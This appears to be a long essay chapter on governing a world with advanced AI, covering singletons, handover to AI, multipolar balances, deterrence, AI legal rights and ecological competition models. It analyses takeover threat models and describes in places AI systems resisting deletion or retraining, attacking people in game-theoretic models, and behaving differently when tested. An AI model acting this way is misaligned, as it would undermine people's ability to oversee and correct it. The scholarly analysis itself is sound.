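In the paper that introduced the term "singleton", Bostrom suggested that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He based this partly on a historical trend toward larger political units. People once lived in small bands, then in chiefdoms and city states, and now in nation states that join international bodies. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 largely self-governing states in 1648, and about seven countries cover the same territory today. The trend has exceptions, such as the breakup of the European colonial empires into dozens of independent countries in the twentieth century.

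A singleton could end races that none of the competitors want. Two countries might both prefer that neither builds a dangerous AI system, yet each builds one because it fears the other will. A treaty helps only if they can detect cheating and punish it. An authority above both could do that, and could also stop companies from cutting safety tests to get ahead.

Bostrom added another argument in 2019, the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody knew beforehand which discoveries would be safe.

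Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few organisations can produce. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If only one person in ten million wanted to do this, about 800 people in today's population would each be able to destroy a city. Ordinary policing would do little to prevent these attacks, because it mostly catches criminals afterwards.

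To survive such a discovery, the world would need policing that could stop almost any individual in advance, and global governance that could stop any state. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device everyone would have to wear, with cameras and microphones monitored by AI. He says the world might need it after such a discovery, but doesn't recommend introducing it now. Advanced AI might help people invent such weapons, and it would also make constant surveillance affordable.

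Claims that only a single power can keep the world safe have a poor record. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseen happened, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or come under one world government. None of these happened. Defenders of Russell's reasoning reply that neither superpower could hope to win a war because nobody developed a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, and that faster progress with AI could end this stalemate. Russell's failed prediction is a good reason to doubt that a single power is the only way to survive, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry between great powers is safe, because the world may have been lucky.

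The greatest danger of a singleton, as Bostrom recognised, is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, but there would be no outside army to remove a world government. East Germans could see that West Germans were richer and freer, but citizens of a singleton would have no other society to compare with their own, so honest mistakes would last longer too.

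A more modest version would have the central authority only prevent anyone from building the most dangerous weapons or more capable AI, and countries would otherwise govern themselves. AI systems of roughly human ability might do the monitoring, and supporters of this version expect them to be much easier to align than a superintelligence. But the arrangement would be stable only if the enforcers could defeat a great power that tried to leave, and enforcers that strong could also take on jobs nobody had given them. All nine nuclear powers would have to join, and the authority would need some way to disarm any that refused.

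### Giving the job to an AI

Some people would rather trust a well-aligned AI with this much power than any human ruler. Critics call this view "handoverism". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. This person did not prefer that outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying.

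Alexander has described several kinds of handover. In one, "President Claude", an aligned AI wins an election. In another, the "Parliament of Angels", every person has an AI representative that votes as they would after studying the issue for thousands of hours (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Teslo thinks Alexander favours a version called "God", in which people ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once they are convinced it is fully aligned.

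These proposals differ in how much control people would keep. Voters could remove President Claude at the next election, if it still allowed elections. The Parliament of Angels would still base decisions on people's preferences, though its members might be open to the same manipulation as any other AI delegate. In the "God" version, people would give up control permanently. That AI would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and on Sparrow's view it would be humanity's master however kindly it behaved.

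The argument for a single controlling authority is that a truly aligned superintelligence would know more than any human government and have no selfish reason to abuse its power. It would presumably let people do any task they could do better themselves. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Establishing benevolence is probably harder. People could give consent through a referendum, but their satisfaction with an AI system's conduct would not prove that it is aligned, especially if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

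The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly rejected handing control to AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

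Rejecting handover is easier than describing a stable alternative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that every other plan for a world with superintelligence either involves something worse or would not last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. OpenAI's proposed limits would be hard to sustain because a company that stopped at them would lose business to one that carried on, so somebody would have to enforce them on everyone. Yet OpenAI counts on the same competition to prevent a concentration of power.

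Mowshowitz discusses a compromise from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which people would stay in charge by monitoring AI systems closely and would use well-aligned systems to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks this would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set one.

People might also never hand power to an AI. Parekh expects that, for at least the next decade, control is more likely to pass to a few companies and the governments that regulate them than to an AI. If so, people who support a single authority because they trust a future AI may first find themselves under a human authority.

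Under Alexander's "plan C", the AI companies that care most about alignment would try to build an aligned AI before anyone builds a dangerous one. They would race as far ahead as they could, pause near the point of danger, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies caught up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as an openly nationalist plan to win the race, because in both, people decide they are the good side and must therefore go faster.

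Buterin tests a rule by asking whether the world would be better if everyone followed it. Plan C fails this test because if every company that considered itself the most careful sped up, they would all have less time for safety. Its defenders can answer that the others will race anyway, so a careful company that slows down only gives up its lead. This may be true for one company, but it is a poor argument for all of them speeding up, since each is part of the reason the others can't slow down.

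### Twenty systems instead of one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the opposite case with a thought experiment in which each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one defeats all the others, there is a 90% chance that a misaligned system will control the future. In a large population of superintelligences, about a tenth would probably be aligned and could act as humanity's advocates.

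With 20 independent systems, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. That looks much better than 90%. But one friendly system among 20 may not be enough to protect anyone, and the odds fall quickly as people need more of them:

| Aligned systems that people need | Chance of having them among 20 |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 88% |
| At least 4 | 13% |
| At least 5 | 4% |
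| At least 10 | 0.0007%, or about 7 in a million |

A single ruler would have a 10% chance of being aligned. Twenty systems offer people better odds than that if four aligned ones are enough to protect them, but worse odds if it takes five. If people needed half the systems on their side, they would have almost no chance. In this thought experiment, having many systems is better only if a small aligned minority can have a large influence.

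Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could keep some influence in a balance among many AI systems, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. If two groups of AI systems were evenly matched, human help could even decide which of them won, so both would have a reason to offer people something. People would need something useful to contribute, such as control of power stations or chip factories, and would have much less to bargain with once machines ran those too.

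The calculation also assumes the systems are independent. If all 20 shared the same flaw, they would be no safer than one. The calculation doesn't show whether real AI systems would fail or take sides together.

The conclusion can also reverse when alignment is likely. If each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, so does a single ruler. Among 20 systems, about two would probably be misaligned, and the chance that all 20 are aligned is only about 12%. The 18 aligned systems might be able to contain the other two, as police and courts contain most criminals, but a single misaligned system would be enough for catastrophe if it could release a disease that kills everyone. The choice between one authority and many therefore depends heavily on whether attack is easier than defence, which is also the main issue in Bostrom's argument about black balls.

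Having many systems has another advantage, which the thought experiment leaves out because it treats alignment as a single draw. Where no system can take over, people can learn from the failures of one and build the next one better, whereas a singleton would have to be right the first time. Developers worked out today's methods for aligning language models by trial and error, and it's unlikely that anyone could have designed them in 2015, before such models existed.

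### Coalitions against a leader

A world of many AI systems will last only if none of them can defeat the others. Some writers expect the weaker ones to join forces against whichever is ahead, as human players do in strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player with more land there gets more cities and soldiers, which can take still more land. This often leads to an easy victory against a computer opponent, but human opponents understand what is happening and combine before it is too late.

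If the leading system has 30 units of power and four rivals have 20 each, the leader can beat any one of them, but any two together have 40. All four have a reason to join forces early, because the leader might otherwise defeat them one at a time. European states formed coalitions like this against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

However, a coalition can form too late. If the leader doubled its power every month while its rivals gained none, it would have 120 units after two months, against their combined 80. How long the rivals would have to act depends on how fast an attack and a defence can be prepared, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model in detail.

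The leader could also break the coalition by making offers to its members. With two of the four rivals on its side, it would have 70 units against 40. In ancient China, several states allied against Qin as it grew stronger, but their alliances kept breaking down, and by 221 BC Qin had conquered them all. AI systems might cooperate better than kings did if they could inspect one another's code and check that a promise was sincere, but this would help the leader's allies just as much as its opponents.

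Even a lasting balance among AI systems might do nothing to protect people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves to avoid fighting one another. They did this in three stages, which preserved the balance among the great powers but left no Polish state. Superintelligent systems might reach a similar bargain, dividing land and energy according to their strength, and people who had no strength would get no share. This is the most serious objection to relying on balance, because the danger increases as AI systems get better at keeping the peace with one another.

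Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if many AI systems fail to keep the peace, humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between them, even if many of the systems were aligned. Laos was officially neutral during the Vietnam War, yet the United States dropped more than two million tons of bombs on it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still lean towards many systems, but they call this judgement tentative and admit that a one-time gamble on a single ruler might be safer if persistent conflict were likely enough.

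The numbers above give an idea of how likely a war that kills everyone would have to be before a single ruler became the better choice. If people need four aligned systems out of 20, they have a 13% chance of getting them. A 25% risk of such a war would reduce this to 10%, the same as with a single ruler. If one aligned system were enough, the risk would have to be nearly 90%.

Competition might also wear away the values of AI systems that started out aligned. Suppose two AI systems are equally rich. One reinvests everything and doubles its wealth every year. The other spends a tenth of its gains on helping people, so it grows by 90% a year. After 45 years the first would be ten times as rich as the second. This differs from Hendrycks's argument about selfish machines because the more successful system gains its advantage by growing faster, without anyone having to copy it.

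The share of wealth needed to help people could shrink as the economy grew, though. Giving eight billion people 10,000 dollars each would cost 80 trillion dollars a year, about two-thirds of what the world now produces. In an economy 1,000 times larger, the same payments would take less than a thousandth of output. A friendly system that survived the early years could then be generous with almost no disadvantage against its rivals. People would be most at risk at the beginning, when supporting them was still expensive and competition for chips and energy was probably fierce.

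### Limited services and better defences

Both designs so far assume that the most capable AI systems will be agents with long-term goals. The engineer Eric Drexler challenged this assumption in 2019 with a proposal called comprehensive AI services. He argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of specialised services. Each would do a limited task with limited resources and then stop.

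A city that wanted a new bridge might ask several services for designs. Other services would look for structural weaknesses, estimate the costs and predict the effects on traffic, and the city council would choose. No system would need the goal of getting a bridge built, so none would have a reason to resist if the council dropped the idea. Some services would help develop others, so AI could still speed up AI research, but the improvements would be spread among many products and teams.

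Computer security offers a small-scale example of how to keep the parts separate. The core program of an operating system, called the kernel, controls what other programs can do. In a kernel called seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a device only if it has explicit permission, and researchers have proved mathematically that this separation works as intended. In a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, autonomous vehicles protected by seL4 withstood the attackers. An AI service that designs bridges could likewise have access only to engineering data.

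The market has mostly favored general-purpose agents over the collections of services Drexler described, because customers would rather hand over a whole job than coordinate dozens of services. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are such agents. A collection of services might also start to behave like one agent if another AI system managed it. Drexler's idea no longer looks like a reliable forecast of what companies will build if left alone, but it is still useful as a way to limit agents by giving each one a narrow task, a deadline and only the access it needs.

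Buterin has argued since 2023 that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and software that can be mathematically proven secure. These technologies would make a world of many AI systems safer without giving anyone the power to watch everyone else.

For example, suppose each person infected with a new disease infects three others, so the number of cases triples at every step. If clean indoor air, quick tests and vaccines prevent 70% of infections, each infected person infects only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out even if nobody finds the person who released the disease. Where such defences are possible, they weaken the case for the surveillance Bostrom describes.

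Defence is difficult because defenders have to prepare for many attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. Some threats, such as nuclear missiles, may have no cheap defence, and others may have only unattractive ones. Against engineered diseases, people have suggested living in large, comfortable bunkers or having tiny disease-fighting machines in their bodies. Voters might well ask why their government couldn't stop a hostile country from making the disease instead, which would bring back the demand for a powerful central authority. Defensive technology probably reduces the need for central control, but nobody knows by how much.

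### Deterrence between states

States may act before it is clear which design will prevail. In 2025 Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage a country's AI project if it seemed close to producing a system that would let that country dominate the world. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one itself.

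Rival states might begin by spying on a government's project to build superintelligence, and then secretly interfere with the training of the model. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of the data centres, and as a last resort bomb the data centres themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think large AI projects are already vulnerable to such attacks. Knowing this, a government should see little point in seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. To make a dispute less likely to become a war, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest keeping data centres away from cities and making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

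Deterring the construction of an AI system is harder than deterring a missile launch. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a company training a better office assistant might use the same chips as a government seeking world domination. A country could also make progress through better software or spread its work over many smaller sites, leaving its rivals with no obvious target. Rivals that acted too early might start a war over a commercial product, but if they waited too long, the new system might already be able to defend itself.

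Nuclear deterrence relied partly on good judgement under pressure. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a false alarm. Even if a balance of power had only a 1% risk of collapsing each year, it would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. Supporters of a singleton can fairly raise this objection to any balance of power, but a singleton would also run a risk each year of becoming a tyranny.

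The same logic produces an argument that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. A country has a strong reason to race only if the first superintelligence would give its owner power over everyone else, but then its rivals have an equally strong reason to attack before it succeeds. Otherwise, coming second is tolerable and there is less need to hurry. The winner might also lose control of a system it had built in a rush, or its own government might use the system to take power at home.

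That argument works best on a government that believes its rivals can see what it is doing and stop it. A government that expects to keep its project secret may race anyway. So may a country that can't win, because staying close behind can prevent the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. Racing to stay close behind might help preserve a balance, but it would leave everyone less time to make their systems safe.

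Deterrence can't make an AI system aligned, so its main value may be to buy time for an agreement. Governments that threaten one another's data centres would still need a way to halt large-scale AI together without trusting one another. In 2025 Buterin suggested that industrial AI chips should keep running only if three international bodies all signed a new authorisation every week. Any of the three could halt large-scale AI by refusing to sign, but each signature would cover every chip in the world, so no body could gain an advantage by stopping only its rivals' machines.

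## Shared law, and rights for AI systems

A balance of power protects only those who can hurt or help the others. Within a country, people mostly rely on law for protection. A shopkeeper can trade safely with a much richer customer because both answer to the same courts. Some legal scholars think human law could cover AI systems too, but they disagree about whether the systems should have rights, duties or both.

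*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed case for rights. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*. They argue that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, and that this would make people safer. Their argument depends only on whether AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

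### Why both sides would strike first

The law now treats an AI system as its owner's property. Suppose a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The owner will want to delete or retrain the old system, which gives it a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the owner's side, so it has a reason to disable them too. The owner gets most of the benefit of the replacement, while everyone shares the danger from this conflict.

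Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humanity and one misaligned AI that might win a fight but can't be sure of it. Each side can attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Human attacks include shutting the AI down, retraining it and controlling it completely.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
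| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both kept the peace. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

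Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might work in some cases. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them but had to treat it well enough that its payoff was 1,500 and theirs was 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight and get 1,000, and people would rather use its labour than leave it alone and get 3,000.

But a small change in the numbers can ruin this arrangement. If a successful attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have at most 2,999 left after giving the AI the 1,000 or more it needs to obey. They would do better to leave the AI alone, and the AI would then do better to attack. The AI would have reason to doubt the promise, since people would gain by breaking it.

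### From one war to many small trades

An ordinary sale is also a prisoner's dilemma. A buyer who already has the goods does best by not paying, and a seller who already has the money does best by not delivering. Courts solve this by penalizing cheating. In the paper's example, each side gains 3 if both keep their word, but someone who cheats loses a lawsuit and ends up with 2.

People and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. Courts could enforce smaller contracts, though. An AI might invent a vaccine for a company in return for computing time to use as it liked, and if the company then refused to provide the time, a judge could order it to.

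A single trade is worth far less than winning a war, but trades can be repeated and a war happens only once. If both sides keep the peace, each has earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack. At one trade a day this would take about four and a half years, but a real economy would make many trades at once.

The AI would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, and property rights, because otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which could seize everything a merchant owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they might never get their money back. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because these rights could let an AI gain power quickly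 or in secret.

One weakness of the model is that it gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks or how much it has already earned. A real AI could trade for ten years, keep the proceeds and then attack. Past trade therefore does little to deter an attack, and peace depends on future trade always being worth more than attacking.

In *44*, a podcast interview about the paper, Filan (2025) asked Salib whether people and AI might fight early because both expected AI to become much stronger. Salib was "medium worried" and agreed that if both could foresee a date when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would have reason to fight at once. People would probably have more reason to hurry, since they would be the side losing strength.

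Each side must also trust the other. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking, because its payoff is then 1,000 instead of nothing, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome even after AI systems gain rights. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it should keep the peace as long as it thinks people are at least 17% likely to do the same. If lasting trade is worth only 5,100, the AI needs to be about 91% sure. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant rights before AI systems become dangerous. People would then be giving up free labour they could still take, which would make their good faith easier to believe.

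There is some evidence that trade encourages peace between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these people had something to offer one another, which might not be true of people and advanced AI.

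### If people have little to sell

As in the earlier bookkeeping example, people can keep selling their work to a machine that is better at everything, though perhaps for very little. Salib and Goldstein add that much depends on what the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that only wants to find prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. If it is short of chips, it may prefer to pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips to find more primes. It might go on hiring people however intelligent it became.

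The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy to live and the AI could do their work with less of it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Filan also raised the possibility that wages might fall below what people need to survive, or that explaining a job to a person might take the AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen and said researchers should find out when. This is a large concession, since the paper accepts that these rights would do little good once people had nothing useful to offer.

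If trade lost its value, people might still keep the peace through threats. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. But this peace would rest on deterrence rather than law, and a false alarm could be as dangerous as the false missile warning Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983.

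### If AI becomes too strong for the courts

A court can rule against a rich company because the company can't defeat the state. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could overpower humanity with almost no loss to itself. The harder case is an AI that isn't yet that strong but uses its rights to become so. It could trade peacefully for years, buy chips and weapons, and attack once it was sure to win.

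Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a fight would be practically certain anyway, so rights would at worst delay it. They admit that the later fight could be worse, because people might have won the earlier one. But the fight is practically certain because of the payoffs they chose. If people could safely control such systems for several more years, then by granting rights early people would give up that control for a peace they already had. Salib and Goldstein think rights would do little harm while AI systems are weak enough to control, but they say it will be hard to tell when that stops being true.

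The rights would come with duties. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, or spend its money on weapons or political influence. Courts would base fines on how much an offence helped the AI gain power. An AI that secretly bought a million chips would face a large fine even if it had not yet hurt anybody. Fines could deter an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose, but only while courts could collect them.

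Salib gave Filan the example of the United States, which could seize Guatemala's natural resources but finds it cheaper to buy its coffee. But trade may stop a strong country from plundering a weak one without protecting the weak one's freedom. In 1954, the CIA organised a coup in Guatemala after its government took land from an American fruit company.

### If AI ends up owning most things

AI could also gain power without breaking any law. A reader of a forum post about the paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether people remain better at producing some goods, or at least good enough for AI to buy from them.

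That is only part of the answer, because people could keep trading and still own a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while people's grows by 5%. After 22 years, AI systems would own more than half. People would be almost three times as rich as before, but they would have less say over what companies built and how anyone used land.

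Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which aren't human and pursue goals of their own. But corporations have human shareholders and managers. A free AI would have no owners or human managers, so its profits would reach people only if it spent them or a government taxed them. The ban on buying political influence would matter a great deal, but governments already struggle to enforce such limits on rich people.

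It is also unclear who would build AI systems that nobody could own. Filan thought companies would have little reason to, which listeners who feared AI might see as an advantage. Salib suggested that an AI could pay its creators 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had made perhaps 100 times their money. That might attract investors, but it would also make every trade with people slightly less worthwhile for the AI.

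### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes giving AI systems legal duties without giving them rights. Developers would train AI agents to obey the law, so an agent would refuse if its owner told it to hack a competitor or bribe an official. The agent would need no money or property, because its training, rather than the threat of a fine, would make it obey.

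This would leave people with more control, but it would work only if the training worked. The o3 experiments described earlier suggest that a model can end up behaving well only when it expects a reward. Fines could still influence an AI whose training had gone wrong, as long as it had something to lose. The two approaches could therefore be combined, with good training as the main protection and penalties as the backup.

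### AI as a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, approach the problem through constitutional law. They count some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. The gorilla in the title is AI, which goes unnoticed as policymakers discuss it as if it were a tool. They argue that these systems already make decisions that matter, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, but they don't claim that AI systems are persons.

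They want to divide power among the four actors through checks and balances, much as constitutions divide it between parliaments, presidents and courts. They also favour polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies make decisions and none commands the rest. Their framework covers economic, physical and official power, and power over what people know and the stories they believe.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object to laws that treat AI as just a product, platform or piece of infrastructure. Data protection law, for example, mostly protects individuals. Suppose one AI system screens job applicants for 1,000 employers. A rejected applicant might be able to challenge the decision, but that would not settle whether one system should have so much influence over hiring across the industry. Treating the system as an actor makes that question harder to overlook.

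Most AI systems belong to companies, so a company could own the AI that was supposed to keep companies in check. It would then control two of the four actors, and it might blame the AI for decisions its own managers had made. For the checks to work, either AI systems would need some independence from their owners, which would make them harder to control, or the law would have to treat an AI's power as its owner's.

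### What people may owe to AI systems

So far the aim has been to protect people, but people already have almost complete power over AI systems. Whether this wrongs the systems depends on whether things can go well or badly for them. Some philosophers think conscious experience is enough for this, some think a being must be able to feel pleasure or pain, and others think it is enough to have goals that can succeed or fail. Scientists also disagree about consciousness, and some of their theories tie it to living brains or bodies. Asking the systems doesn't settle the matter, since their stated preferences change with the task.

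Salib and Goldstein think even people who care mainly about AI welfare should argue for AI rights on grounds of human safety. Many animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common, and most consumers will pay little to prevent it. Rights that also protect people would have a better chance of passing. And if AI systems know their own interests better than people do, the freedom to make their own bargains might help them more than welfare rules would.

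That is probably good political advice, but people who grant rights for their own safety can withdraw them for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say that overriding such rights to protect people would have lower moral stakes than overriding human rights. If AI systems do have interests, they would be safe only while it suited people, much like the slaves of Pettit's kindly master.

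*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) defends owning AI systems, even conscious ones, as a transitional arrangement. It sorts systems into five tiers by consciousness, self-awareness and agency. Third-tier systems would get protections like those in animal welfare law, and fifth-tier systems would get limited civil rights, but not the right to vote or reproduce. This scheme could prevent a good deal of suffering, but it would not end domination, because the owners would still make most of the decisions.

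### Votes for minds that can be copied

Voting rights would be especially difficult. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have pointed out that digital minds could multiply far faster than people, because software can be copied. Suppose a country has 50 million voters and gives an AI the vote. If the AI and its copies doubled every hour, they would outnumber the human voters in 26 hours, given enough computers. A company could also train an AI to support its favourite party before copying it.

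The country could make all the copies share one vote, which seems fair while they are identical. After ten years of different work, though, they might disagree as much as human siblings do, and a million separate minds would still have one vote between them. Making new copies wait 18 years to vote, as children do, would only delay the problem. Limiting the number of copies would work better, but whoever set the limit would also decide how many votes AI systems had.

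Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should be able to vote. They observe that immigrants and foreign companies can enforce contracts in the United States even though they can't vote in most elections, and that governments seldom tax them so heavily that trade stops being worthwhile. But an immigrant can usually go home and a foreign company may have its own government to defend it, while an AI system without a vote would have neither protection.

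### Control for safety and fair treatment

The methods that make AI safer could be serious wrongs if AI systems have interests. Developers read a model's reasoning, test the model in invented situations, retrain it if they dislike its aims and shut it down when they have a better one. Doing the same to a person would mean spying on them, deceiving them, altering their mind and perhaps killing them. But people can't safely give up these methods while they are unsure how a system would behave without such controls.

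*Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that people could give AI agents the independence they ask for, and eventually many of the rights that adults have. It concedes that this would look risky and be very unpopular if the agents had already shown signs of misalignment. Salib told Filan that some monitoring would still be acceptable, much as police enforce the law on people, but that controlling an AI so that it does only what its owner wants would count as an attack in the game.

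Some steps would be easy to take. A company can store a retired model instead of deleting it, so that it could be run again if it turned out to have interests. Salib mentioned that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-4 on a hard drive for future historians. Storage would not give a model a life it might value, but it would avoid an irreversible mistake. It would be much harder to decide how to treat a system that was both conscious and dangerous, because controls meant to protect people might wrong the system.

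### Two futures with obedient machines

Bess (2018), in *Wisdom at the Brink*, imagines two futures with very intelligent robots called Synthias, both told by people who live in them. In the first, set in 2114, the Freedom Party controls the robots and has a monopoly on military force. Everyone has a comfortable income and free education and health care. The opposition may hold rallies and criticise the government on the radio, but there are no real elections. The narrator, a retired engineer, is delighted and thinks the critics are ungrateful.

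In the second story, set in 2119, the United Nations controls the Synthias on behalf of all humanity, and countries take turns on the Security Council. The robots propose most laws and policies, which the council debates and usually accepts. Bruce, who works for the UN, says this arrangement still sometimes feels like a dictatorship.

People live comfortably in both worlds, but only people in the second have representatives who can refuse what those in control of the robots want. The right to refuse might mean little if council members could no longer judge the alternatives themselves. The council would probably need independent advisers and some practice at refusing.

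Bess also thinks a monopoly on advanced AI need not lead to tyranny if decent people hold it. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world between 1945 and 1949, and Gorbachev let Eastern Europe go without a war. These leaders showed restraint, though Gorbachev also believed the Soviet empire was in economic decline. But the public would still depend on its rulers' good character, and Pettit objects to that kind of dependence.

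The Synthias are property in the cooperative future, just as they were under the Freedom Party. Their designers made them friendly and eager to please, so nobody in either story has to ask what they might want for themselves. The cooperative future is fairer to people, but if the Synthias did have interests, the change would only have given them new owners.

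## Ecological and symbiotic designs

Legal rights protect people through bargains, which work only while people have something to offer. Some writers look to ecology for an alternative, because many species share a forest or a reef without contracts or courts. Ecologists have studied what makes this coexistence last, and their findings give reasons for both caution and hope.

### When two species compete

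In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra each worked out equations for two species that compete for the same food or space. Let *H* stand for the amount of human activity and *A* for the amount of AI activity, both in units that take up land and energy:

d*H*/d*t* = *r* × *H* × (1 − (*H* + *a* × *A*)/*K*)

d*A*/d*t* = *s* × *A* × (1 − (*A* + *b* × *H*)/*L*)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two activities grow. *K* and *L* are the levels that people and AI, respectively, would reach alone, and *r* and *s* are their growth rates when there is plenty of room. *a* measures how much one AI unit crowds people compared with one more human unit. If *a* is 0.5, two AI units crowd people as much as one human unit does. Likewise, *b* measures how much one human unit crowds AI compared with one more AI unit.

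Suppose AI has reached its own ceiling, *L*, and people have nearly disappeared. Human activity can recover only if *a* × *L* is less than *K*, because otherwise the bracket in the first equation isn't positive. By the same reasoning, AI can recover from near-disappearance only if *b* × *K* is less than *L*. If both are true, neither side can drive the other out, and they settle into stable coexistence. The condition is therefore

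*a* < *K*/*L* and *b* < *L*/*K*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people could reach 100 units alone and AI could reach 1,000. Each AI unit must then slow human growth less than a tenth as much as a human unit does. If AI could reach 10,000, the limit would be a hundredth. AI's half of the condition is much easier to meet, since a human unit only has to slow AI growth less than 10 times as much as an AI unit does, or 100 times in the second case.

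Human activity falls as the limit on AI activity rises, even if no AI system behaves differently. If each unit of AI activity reduces human activity by 0.05 units, and human activity doesn't reduce AI activity, human activity settles at 50 units when the AI limit is 1,000 and falls to zero when it is 2,000. Lowering the reduction to 0.001 units would delay this, but if the AI limit doubled every year from 1,000, it would pass 100,000 in less than seven years and human activity would again fall to zero.

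The growth rates don't appear in the condition. A faster-growing competitor crowds people out sooner, but whether it does so at all depends on how large it can grow and how much each unit of it takes from people. People could try to limit either one, for example by capping AI's total energy use or by making data centres build their own power supply on land nobody else wants.

Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, doubts that AI would need to compete with people, arguing that humans expect zero-sum competition because they must eat other living things to survive, and that a machine needn't share this outlook. People could then negotiate with AI instead of trying to control it. But plants, which make their own food from sunlight, still compete fiercely for light. A beech tree kills the seedlings beneath it simply by growing, and data centres could take land and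 power in much the same way.

Dozens of kinds of plankton share a few nutrients, although simple theory suggests they shouldn't be able to coexist. They may manage it because conditions in the water change before any one kind can outcompete the others. Changing conditions are unlikely to protect people from a capable AI, which could probably adapt faster than they could.

### When each side benefits from the other

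In mutualism, both species gain. Soybean roots house bacteria that give the plant nitrogen in return for sugar. If some of the bacteria supply too little, the plant reduces their oxygen. But if a farmer adds nitrogen fertiliser, the plant needs the bacteria less and forms fewer of the nodules they live in, even if they have been supplying enough nitrogen.

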